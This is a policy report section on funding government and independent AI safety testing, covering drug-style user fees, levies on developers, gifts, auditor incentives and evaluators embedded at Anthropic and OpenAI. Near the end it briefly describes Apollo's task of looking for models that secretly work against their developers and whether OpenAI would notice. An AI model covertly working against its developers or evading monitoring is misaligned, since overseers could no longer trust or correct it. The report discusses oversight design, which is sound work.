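Credit ratings allow a better comparison, because some agencies charge the company that issues the debt and others charge investors. Issuers want high ratings so they can borrow more cheaply, while investors want to know whether they will be repaid.

Strobl and Xia (2011), in a study that Duflo and colleagues summarise, compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. A general difference in method would not easily explain this pattern, because one agency's formula should not become stricter when its rival has more to gain. This is still weaker evidence than an experiment, because companies that bring an agency a lot of business may differ from others in ways that also affect their ratings.

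Incentives can also differ within a single agency. Griffin and Tang (2011), according to the same summary, looked at ratings of CDOs, investments built from bundles of loans and other debts. The agency's surveillance team judged the CDOs more accurately than the team closer to the business, and the difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades. Since both teams worked for the same agency, remedies other than changing who pays are possible. An AI safety institute could, for example, exclude the staff who negotiate access with developers from decisions about what to publish.

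### Political control of CAISI

Taxpayer funding frees an institute from financial dependence on developers, but leaves it answerable to politicians. CAISI's experience in 2026 shows how much politicians can affect an institute without changing its budget.

In April the White House removed Collin Burns as the center's director, four days after he started. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that this happened after officials realised Burns had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. The removal looks more like a response to one company than the use of a general rule, because Burns had already started the job and Transformer reports that CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once worked at OpenAI. However, a director's conflicts of interest matter more than those of other staff, and a rule against hiring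 people straight from an AI company could be a reasonable protection against capture.

Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. The administration gave no public reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. An official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). His departure is therefore poor evidence of political pressure. The head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, took over as acting director.

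The reported halt to publication is more serious. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented a new executive order. CAISI continued to test models internally. The same people said White House officials had ordered the center to take down its May announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

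Governments can have good reasons to keep some results secret, since a detailed report on a model's hacking abilities might help attackers. But a pause in publication to put an order into effect should have an end date or a rule for deciding which results to publish afterwards, and the administration has announced neither.

Despite the halt, CAISI and AISI jointly published their assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July. That is little help to anyone who wants to know about American models. If the administration allowed reports about foreign rivals but not about American companies, readers would get a distorted view of the risks even if every published result was correct.

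By October the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, described a less formal arrangement, in which the center's officials had been asked to report to a White House office. The center still had no permanent director and was not publishing its research.

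The wider rules for testing are also secret. CBS News reported in September that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it completed in August. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined to give a non-profit group key documents about the framework, despite an earlier agreement to settle the group's request. Without these documents, outsiders cannot check what the government asks of developers or how it uses the results.

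Some people hope that moving closer to the White House will bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more funding, according to ABC News. The move could also give the testers more say, since CAISI had little influence when the government restricted Anthropic's models. Critics quoted in the same article worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. If that happened, developers could capture a taxpayer-funded institute through its political superiors without paying it anything.

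In this case, however, OpenAI, a leading developer, supported CAISI by speaking to officials about preserving the institute's power. OpenAI had its own reasons for wanting a strong federal tester, but its support shows that developers are not always the main threat to an institute's independence.

In the reported cases of interference, the administration used its power over appointments and its authority to give instructions, not budget cuts. It would have kept both powers even if developers had funded the center.

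AISI can still publish, but funding doesn't explain the difference, because taxpayers fund both institutes. AISI is a directorate of a government department, so British ministers could probably give it a similar instruction. A law would offer more protection than a new source of income if it gave each institute's director a fixed term and required the institute to publish results unless there was a specific security reason not to. The American bill to establish CAISI in law would at least make it harder for a future administration to close the center. According to Transformer, the bill also calls for a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to a different department, because the Commerce Department's task of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety testing.

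### What a new payer would change

Funding tests with fees from developers instead of taxpayers' money might also change who chooses the tester. If each developer could buy its tests from any approved provider, it would have the same power of choice that made the old Gujarat system so unreliable. Developers would not gain that power if a government body still assigned the tester.

A developer that dislikes AISI's findings can already withhold its next model from testing, and voluntary fees would let it withhold money too. A compulsory levy would secure the money, but the developer could still refuse access unless the law required it to cooperate. Even compulsory payments can give an industry influence over a regulator's priorities, a concern also raised by the fees that drug companies pay for reviews of their medicines.

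The government would keep control of publication unless the law changed that too. If developers had paid all of CAISI's costs in 2026, the White House could still have removed Burns and told the center to stop publishing.

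## Charging developers for government testing

Developers could support a government institute through a user fee, a levy or a gift. A company pays a user fee to a public body for handling its product. Developers would owe a levy whether or not anyone tested their models. A gift can be money or free use of a model.

| Route | Who sets the amount | If a company refuses | New law needed |
|---|---|---|---|
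| Fee for a voluntary test | The institute, normally at cost | Its model goes untested | Probably not |
| Fee for a compulsory approval | The legislature or a regulator, by formula | It cannot sell the product | Yes |
| Levy on large developers | The legislature sets the rules, a regulator the yearly total | It owes a debt and may face fines | Yes |
| Gift | The giver | Nothing happens | No |

Fees for voluntary tests would have precedents. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, already charges laboratories to calibrate their instruments, and British departments can charge for optional services. The institutes would still need permission to keep the income, which otherwise goes to the national treasury. A mandatory charge is close to a tax, so it needs an Act of Parliament or Congress.

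### How drug companies pay for reviews

The best-known user fees are those that drug manufacturers pay the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new medicines. In the early 1990s, a decision on a new drug typically took more than two years because the agency had too few reviewers. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge manufacturers and hire more staff. In return, the agency promised to meet review deadlines.

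The system now works like this:

1. Every five years the FDA negotiates its performance goals and fees with the industry, and Congress passes a new law. The current one runs to September 2027.
2. The FDA raises about 20% of each year's total from applications and 80% from annual fees on approved drugs. In fiscal 2025 an application with clinical data cost about $4.3m, and the annual fee was about $404,000 per product.
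3. A company pays when it applies, and the FDA keeps the money if it turns the drug down. Small companies can get the fee for their first application waived.
4. The FDA aims to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of urgent ones within six. For new active ingredients, the clock starts after a 60-day initial check.
5. Congress has to keep its own spending on drug review above a minimum, or the FDA cannot collect the fees.

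Most of the money therefore comes from drugs already on sale, through a charge that is more like a levy than a fee for a review.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI, reports that fees supplied $2.4bn (52%) of the FDA's $4.6bn budget for medical product safety in 2024, which also covers medical devices. In a history of drug approval in the medical journal JAMA, Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim (2020) estimated that in 2018 fees covered about 80% of the salaries of the people who review new drugs.

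### Faster reviews and disputed effects on safety

The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. But Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues (2003), writing in the journal Health Affairs, found that the number of reviewers explained the change and that the source of their pay made no difference. If they are right, Congress could have sped up reviews just as much by using taxpayers' money to pay the same number of reviewers.

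The evidence on safety is mixed. The audit office found that companies had withdrawn, for safety reasons, 3.1% of the drugs approved in the eight years before the fees and 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. With four-year periods, the share rose from 1.6% to 5.3%. Withdrawals are so rare that the result depends largely on which years are compared.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved in the last two months before an FDA review deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn later or to need a serious new warning. This suggests that reviewers rushed some decisions, although FDA staff disputed the data in a published reply. Olson (2008), in *The Risk We Bear*, also linked faster reviews to more serious side effects.

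Earlier access to medicines saves lives too. A cost-benefit analysis of the fee laws by Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster approval saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their worst-case estimate of the harm from drugs later withdrawn was 56,000 years, so on those numbers the laws were clearly worth having.

Most of this research measures the effect of speed, and a legislature could impose the same deadlines on an agency funded entirely by taxpayers. The limits on how the fees could be spent are a clearer sign of industry influence. Until 2002, the FDA could not spend them on monitoring drugs after approval, so the money went to the quick decisions companies wanted. Developers who paid for AI testing might similarly prefer fast checks before a launch to long studies of models already in use.

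### Proposals to copy drug fees for AI

*Certified Safe* proposes that advanced AI should need approval, much as aircraft do. A company would need permission before training a model above a high computing threshold. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the company would plan experiments to show that the model met them. The company could release the model only after the regulator had checked the results.

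User fees are a small part of this plan. The paper suggests they could fund the regulator, as they do the FDA, and warns they might lead to regulatory capture. It does not propose an amount, but predicts the regulator would need far less than the FDA, which oversees about 30,000 medical products. The fees could help trusted developers run some of the automated tests themselves, so the regulator would need fewer experts, who are scarce. That would save public money, but those tests would lose the independence that makes a government test useful.

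In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) also use drug fees as a model. They argue that companies should pay because they create the risks, profit from the products and know most about the dangers. Their proposed "evaluation fee" would rise with the expected work, so a developer would pay more for a new family of models than for a small update. Companies would have to pay in advance and could not choose their tester.

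The fee in this second proposal would pay private organisations, but the FDA comparison fits a government institute better, since FDA reviewers are public employees. The comparison is still imperfect for both, because FDA reviewers mainly examine the results of trials manufacturers have already run at their own expense, whereas AISI and CAISI run tests themselves. An AI fee that covered testing could therefore be large relative to the institute's size. AISI evaluates about ten frontier models a year, so recovering its whole £66m budget for 2025/26 through fees would take about £6.6m per model, although much of that budget pays for other work.

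The decisive difference is that a drug company cannot sell its product without approval, while an AI developer can release its model without approval from AISI or CAISI, or even a test. The drug company pays $4.3m for a chance to enter the market and would probably pay far more.

### Charging for a voluntary test

A developer will pay a voluntary fee only if it values the test enough to justify the fee and other burdens, such as staff time and the risk of bad publicity. Anthropic declined a test of Mythos 5.1 even though there was no fee.

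Fees could also drive developers away, because much of an institute's cost does not depend on how many models it tests. IFP's plan for CAISI assigns $24.6m to developing tests and standards, and that cost is the same whether five developers take part or ten. When some leave, the rest have to pay more, which could lead others to leave too.

In a hypothetical example, an institute has fixed testing costs of £9m a year and could test ten models. After subtracting their own costs, developers value the test at £3m each for two models, £1.2m each for three, £0.5m each for another three and £0.1m each for the last two. The tests are worth £11.3m to developers in total, which is more than the institute's £9m cost.

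| Fee per model | Models submitted | Fee income | Fee needed to cover £9m from those models |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 10 | £0 | £0.9m |
| £0.9m | 5 | £4.5m | £1.8m |
| £1.8m | 2 | £3.6m | £4.5m |
| £4.5m | 0 | £0 | none would work |

No single fee covers the cost. The institute could raise at most £6m, by charging either £1.2m or £3m, and at either fee it would lose at least half the models. It could raise more by charging developers what the test is worth to them, but they have a strong incentive to understate that value.

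The models that drop out would not be the safest ones, because a developer puts a low value on a test if it expects a damaging result or if its product mainly endangers people who never bought it, however useful the test would be to the public. A modest fee that covered only computing time would do less harm, but it would raise little money, because computing is a small part of the costs in IFP's plan.

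A government that wants substantial fee income therefore has to make testing compulsory or offer something valuable in return, such as access to government contracts. Compulsory testing would remove the spiral, but it would also make the institute a gatekeeper, with more work and more pressure from companies that need a favourable result.

### Levies already in force

A levy avoids the spiral without requiring every model to pass a test, because a developer owes the money even if it refuses to cooperate. Britain, the European Union and New York State all charge technology companies this way.

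Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires social media and search companies, among others, to protect users from illegal and harmful material. The Act requires large providers to cover Ofcom's yearly costs for this work, in proportion to their worldwide revenue from the regulated services. Ministers set the threshold at £250m of such revenue, and providers with less than £10m from British users are exempt. The first charging year began in April 2026. Ofcom can fine companies that do not pay.

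Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission charges a yearly fee to providers of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It estimates its supervision costs, about €45m for the first year, and divides them among the providers according to their number of users. But no provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income, so one that makes a loss pays nothing. The other providers make up the difference.

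Meta and TikTok challenged their first bills. Meta complained that a loss-making company with a huge number of users could leave its share of the cost to others. On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions on the narrower ground that the Commission had set out its method for counting users in decisions addressed to individual companies. The court held that such an essential part of the calculation belonged in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and member states can block.

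The companies got no immediate refund because the court kept the fees in place while the Commission corrected the procedure, for up to 12 months after the judgments became final. The Commission called the problem purely formal and said it would adopt the method for calculating the fees as a delegated act, then issue new decisions. The principle of charging platforms survived, and a government designing an AI levy could avoid the same dispute by putting the formula in the law.

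New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, makes large frontier developers cover the full cost of administering it. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* divides this cost "in pro rata shares" and sets penalties for late payment, but does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, number of models or something else. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a large developer is one whose group had more than $500m of revenue in the previous calendar year.

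Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that New York has budgeted $10.4m to implement the law. If the state recovered all of it from OpenAI and Anthropic alone, an equal split would cost each company $5.2m. A split in proportion to their current revenue run rates would cost Anthropic $6.4m and OpenAI $4.0m. More companies will probably qualify, which would lower these bills.

New York's levy on industry funds a regulator that receives safety plans and incident reports, but the law does not guarantee industry money for testing. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55m in "donations and capital", will evaluate AI systems and help the regulator review companies' safety plans.

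*Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes a bill that would create an AI security office in the U.S. Commerce Department. The biggest developers would have to hire private verifiers licensed by that office, but the summary lists no fee or levy to fund the office itself.

### Revenue, profit, spending or computing power

The basis of a levy determines which developers pay. Revenue is the simplest choice, since companies already report it and auditors check it. A revenue levy also puts most of the bill on developers with many customers. But revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, so a developer such as Moonshot could give away a model that helps attackers and owe very little.

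A revenue levy is also hard to apply to large technology groups. Google sells AI inside its search, advertising and office products, and could argue for years about how much of its income comes from Gemini. Charging on the whole group's revenue would end that argument but distort how the levy is shared. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of roughly $400bn in 2025. It would pay about three quarters of a levy on Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI alone, largely because of its advertising revenue.

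A levy on profit would collect nothing from OpenAI and Anthropic while they lose money. What a company owed would also depend on accounting decisions, since a single non-cash charge made up most of Anthropic's large net loss. The EU's cap also depends on profit, so if Britain copied it for AI, Google would pay for the testing of its loss-making rivals.

A levy on capital spending would have a large base, but much of it would not fall directly on AI developers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own many of the data centres that developers rent, so these owners would pay a levy on buildings and chips first, and developers would pay only through higher rents.

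The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains a better measure of investment. It counts everything a company spends on developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, regardless of how the company accounts for the expense. The bill uses this figure to decide which developers face the strictest duties. A levy based on it would apply to companies that spend heavily before they earn anything, but it would also charge companies for spending on security and safety tests. Lawmakers could exclude those items, but companies would then have a reason to label ordinary product work as safety work.

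Computing power is closer to what worries governments, because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists taxes on the number of calculations a company performs, on data-centre electricity and on tokens, the small pieces of text that models produce for customers. But these taxes are meant to discourage waste. A company that trained an equally dangerous model with less computing power would pay less, even though the model would be no easier to test.

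Efficiency gains would also make any fixed threshold outdated. *Certified Safe* cites a forecast that training a model at its proposed threshold, which cost over $150m in 2024, would cost $1m by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. A threshold set at a fixed number of calculations would miss some dangerous models that need less computing, while cheaper chips would push more small companies over it. New York originally defined large developers by computing power, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment replaced this with the revenue test.

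Revenue is the most practical of these bases, with a threshold high enough to spare small developers. Computing power could still help define which companies train frontier models, as it does in New York.

### A levy that raises $173m

AISI's £66m budget for 2025/26 is about $89m. Adding the $84m that IFP estimates for a fully equipped CAISI gives $173m. Dividing this by OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate of $131bn gives the levy rate:

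$173m ÷ $131bn = 0.13%

Anthropic would pay about $107m a year and OpenAI about $66m. If they passed the whole cost on to customers, a $20 monthly subscription would rise by less than three cents. Exempting the first $500m of each company's revenue would hardly change the rate. Calculating the rate from their third-quarter revenue multiplied by four ($108bn) would raise it to 0.16%.

| Base | Size of the base | Rate needed for $173m |
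|---|---|---|
| Two developers' combined run rate | $131bn | 0.13% |
| Their third-quarter revenue times four | $108bn | 0.16% |
| Their profits | none at present | no rate would work |
| Four technology companies' capital spending in 2026 | $730bn | 0.024% |

Tax authorities usually charge on completed accounts, so the levy in this example would lag behind Anthropic's growth. The company's revenue for 2025 was only $4.59bn, and at 0.13% of that, its bill in 2026 would have been about $6m instead of $107m. A levy based on the latest quarter would follow growth more closely but would need new reporting rules.

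A fixed rate would also bring in twice as much if developers' revenue doubled, whether or not the institutes had twice as much to do. Ofcom and the European Commission avoid this by setting the total first and then dividing it among the companies that pay. For AI testing, Parliament or Congress could approve the institute's budget as it does now and let the rate rise or fall to match.

No single authority could collect the levy for both countries. If British sales were 4% of the two companies' revenue, Britain would need to charge 1.7% of those sales to cover AISI. Charging on worldwide revenue, as Ofcom does, would lower the rate to 0.07%, but if ten countries did the same, the companies would pay ten times as much. Governments could agree to share tests and costs, though the current American administration seems unlikely to join a British levy.

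Industry is likely to oppose a levy even at these low rates. techUK's members wanted more funding for AISI and no new business taxes, and a levy would provide only the funding.

A levy also doesn't guarantee testers access to models. Unless the law required developers to cooperate, Anthropic could pay its share and still refuse to let AISI test Mythos 5.2.

### Gifts of money and model credits

Gifts are the only one of these routes that developers already use on a large scale. They need no legislation, but so far they have funded research associated with the institutes rather than tests of the donors' own models.

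The largest is a package of up to £200m in model credits for Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab. Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will each provide £100m. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats and help develop vaccines and treatments faster. It will be an independent non-profit, so the credits do not add to AISI's budget.

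Credits cannot pay salaries or buy laboratory equipment. They are worth up to twice the £100m in cash that the government is giving the lab, which will encourage its scientists to build their work around the two companies' models. The companies also set the prices that determine how much computing the credits buy. If OpenAI doubled its prices, £100m in credits would buy half as much.

The companies could gain future customers among British scientists and learn from biosecurity experts how their models perform on difficult work. They may also expect goodwill from a government that could one day regulate them. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quotes warm praise for the lab from Matt Clifford, who leads Anthropic's international affairs and previously advised the Prime Minister on AI. His career is a good reason to publish the terms of the gift, though it is not evidence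 that anyone did Anthropic a favour.

AISI's Alignment Project comes closer to funding the institute itself. It supports outside research on making AI systems act as people intend. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts the fund at more than £27m in February 2026, including £5.6m from OpenAI. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also support it, as do charities and public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, but the announcement gives an amount only for OpenAI.

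OpenAI's £5.6m contribution is about a fifth of the fund and equals 8% of AISI's 2025/26 budget. If the company withdrew it, some researchers would lose grants, but AISI could go on testing models. OpenAI says it gave the money because the hardest problems need independent teams that test different assumptions. It can also use the results of all the research, which costs almost five times what it contributed. Its rivals can read the published results too, so a company acting only in its own interest might have left the others to pay.

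The gift could also help OpenAI as a supplier. In July 2025 it signed an agreement with the British government that covered AI security research, possible investment in data centres and the use of its models in public services. Computer Weekly's *UK government signs partnership with OpenAI* lists education, justice, defence and security among those services, and reports that some of the government's own tools already ran on ChatGPT. Nothing published links the donation to any contract, but a department that hopes for investment from a company, buys its products and accepts its gifts has several reasons not to offend it.

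The American proposal, the EPIC Act, would place a non-profit between donors and the government's testers. This NIST Foundation could collect money from companies and philanthropists to support NIST, including CAISI. IFP thinks it could fund large fellowship programmes and joint projects with industry, which are awkward to run on ordinary federal money. CAISI would still need appropriations for its core work. Members of Congress have introduced the bill in two successive Congresses, and it will lapse unless it passes before the current one ends in early January 2027.

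Companies that donated to the foundation could gain trained recruits, influence over which projects went ahead and closer ties to the people who write technical standards. Philanthropists would have less commercial interest in the results, though they might have strong views about which AI risks matter most.

A similar foundation for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American medical research agency, shows that an intermediary doesn't remove a donor's influence. In 2012 the National Football League pledged the foundation $30m for research, including on brain injuries. In 2015 the NIH awarded a study to a team led by a scientist who had criticised the league. Taxpayers, not the league, paid the study's cost of about $16m. Democrats on a House committee concluded in 2016 that the league had tried to steer the research, which the league denied.

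The NIH could go ahead because it had enough money of its own. CAISI, with an appropriation of $10m, would find it much harder to replace a gift of that size. The foundation could protect CAISI by collecting the full amount before a project starts, refusing conditions on who does the work and limiting each developer's share of the funding. Those rules would probably put off only the donors who wanted a say in the research.

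## Paying independent testers outside government

A few small organisations outside government, most of them non-profits, already test frontier models. Demand for their work rose suddenly in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring outside evaluators into their offices. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that nobody had settled who would fund the evaluators, how much they could see or whom they would report to. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money".

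### Who tests now, and who pays them

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. Donors provide nearly all of its income. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it makes "significant" free use of their models. METR's *Featured Research* adds that it takes no compensation for assessing companies. Taxpayers contribute a little: METR lists AISI among its supporters and has a small contract with the European AI Office.

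METR has tightened its rules on donations. In an older forum post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, its chief executive was open to gifts from AI company employees, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of METR's funding. *Why donate?* now rules out any gift made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company.

METR has raised substantial funds while refusing this money. In *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), METR announced about $17m from a group of philanthropists. It wrote in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5m in 2026. By August 2026 METR had raised $71m in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). That is about seven times CAISI's yearly appropriation, and would fund the three lines of work for more than four years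 at $5m a year each.

But Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR still struggles to hire enough researchers. METR's chief executive had earlier blamed this partly on a lack of money, because AI companies pay so well, but more donations have evidently not been enough to solve the problem.

METR also has critics, including David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration. Infobae reports that some METR staff used to work at the companies it tests, and that several large donors have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on studying AI risks. Donors with strong views on those risks could influence which questions a tester asks, even if they never see a draft report.

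Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, started in 2023 on philanthropic grants. In November 2026 it agreed to examine OpenAI's models from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what Apollo will see and look for, but mentions no fee. Readers of a METR report can rule out a payment from the tested company, but to do the same for Apollo's work at OpenAI they would need to see the contract or a similar public rule.

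Commercial testers can have closer ties to developers. In February 2025 the American institute authorised Scale AI as its first outside evaluator, as FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported. Developers could have Scale test a model once and then choose whether to share the results with safety institutes around the world. Scale mainly sells training data, so AI developers are its natural customers. Four months later Meta, a frontier developer, bought 49% of the company.

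### When the developer hires its auditor

The simplest way to pay for outside testing is the way companies pay for financial audits. The developer chooses a firm, agrees with it on what to examine, and pays the bill. The business that creates the risk provides the money, and funding can grow with demand without a vote in a legislature. However, the firm wants to be hired again, so it has an incentive to go easy on the developer.

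Suppose, for example, that an auditor expects to earn £5m in profit from a client over several years, and that an honest but harsh report would raise the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points. The honest report then has an expected cost of £2m. If a softened report has a 10% chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the auditor £10m, the softened report has an expected cost of only £1m. Checks that raised the chance of discovery to 25% would increase that to £2.5m, more than the cost of the honest report. Alternatively, a contract that the client cannot easily cancel might cut the added risk of losing the client to 15 percentage points, which would reduce the expected cost of the honest report to £750,000, less than the original £1m for the softened one.

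Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards that would change both sides of this calculation. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. An accreditation programme would give auditors more to lose if someone discovered a bad report. Auditors would set their own criteria instead of only confirming the tests a company had selected. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Its board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report, while the public might get a shortened one.

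Brundage and colleagues say other ways of paying auditors should be explored "urgently", because an auditor's financial dependence on its client remains a risk even with these safeguards. They also recommend that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund public assessments of audit quality.

Brundage founded a non-profit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), to promote such audits. AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* reports that AVERI had raised $7.5m towards a goal of $13m, which would cover 14 staff for two years. That goal works out at about $464,000 per person per year, a third more than IFP assumes for a technical employee at CAISI. One of AVERI's donors is the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business that could gain customers if audits became common.

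A better auditor cannot make up for weak tests. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research warns that results may reveal little about how a model behaves outside the test settings. A developer that pays for an audit may therefore get an honest report that poorly predicts how its model will behave elsewhere.

### Laws and pledges that create demand

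A developer has little reason to buy an audit unless customers or insurers ask for it or the law requires it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, with stricter rules for uses such as health and defence. Several states have begun to address this through law. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to work like financial accounting firms, checking safety procedures and compliance with the law.

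Illinois SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. When a law requires a company to get an audit, the company normally pays for it, as with financial audits. How independent the Illinois audits are will depend heavily on whether developers can choose any auditor they like. A year is also a long time between audits in this industry. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems, so they would add new reviews after major releases and serious incidents.

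Audit laws may support only a small profession at first. If five developers each spent $3m a year on audits, the $15m would pay for about 43 technical employees at IFP's rate.

In its original 2025 form, California's SB 813 would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. California's AB 1405 would originally have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct. Neither the defence nor the register would fund audits. The defence would give developers a reason to buy certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

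The voluntary White House accord also creates demand for independent testers. NPR quotes its promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could keep that promise by hiring a commercial firm or by giving access to a non-profit that charges nothing, so the accord does not settle who pays.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, claims the accord has a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably gain from a rule requiring auditors to be accredited. Her question is still fair, because a promise to use an independent auditor means little until someone decides which auditors count as independent.

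### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has given six METR researchers roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. This includes company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues.

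METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR can then tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it thought the request was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors at the largest banks. Unlike METR's researchers, who are there at Anthropic's invitation, those inspectors work for the state and have legal powers.

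METR takes no payment for such work, so its donors in effect cover the six salaries, which would total about $2.1m a year at $350,000 each. The donors are subsidising the oversight of a company that investors valued at $1.5tn in November, much as taxpayers do when AISI tests the company's models free. Similar teams at all six companies that signed the accord would cost $12.6m a year. METR could afford that from its recent fundraising, but it would have to find 36 researchers.

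Anthropic has also set up two lower tiers of outside evaluators. Groups in the bottom tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Groups in the middle tier see more and don't need permission. UA.News does not report who pays the groups in either tier.

OpenAI's first agreements, signed on 16 November with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, give each organisation a more limited task. Apollo will look for models that could secretly work against their developers and check whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

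Goodfire's job is closer to consulting. Its researchers will help debug models during training, and the results are mainly for OpenAI's staff, although Goodfire will also publish what it finds. A tester who helps build a model may later be reluctant to criticise it, which is a reason to have someone else assess the finished product.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. The access rules have drawn more criticism. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR story, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She says only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo's team,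 Apollo must tell OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet. It also said it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the programme falls short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access.

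OpenAI employees may also hesitate to speak. In October the company fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them told CNBC they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Either way, evaluators who rely on talking to staff will learn less if the staff fear for their jobs.

Donations fund METR's work at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it has no client fees to lose, but each developer still decides how much METR can see. At Anthropic it can follow questions across much of the company, while at OpenAI it has two defined assessments.

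### A pooled fund

Instead of paying testers one by one, developers could put money into a pooled fund that hires them. Koivula and Tlaie base their version on Germany's TÜV inspection associations. In 1865, when regular boiler inspections were not yet common, a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several others. More than 20 business owners then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. They had a strong reason to join, since an explosion could destroy their own premises. AI developers may have less reason to do so, because much of the harm from a model could fall on people unconnected to its developer.

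The AI fund would work like this:

1. Each leading company pays in 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Philanthropists can add money.
2. An independent non-profit runs the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.
3. The fund sets the conditions for testers, such as experience in red-teaming and good internal security, and approves a list of test methods.
4. The fund, not the company, chooses and pays each tester.
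5. A tester that works with a single company moves on after a set period.

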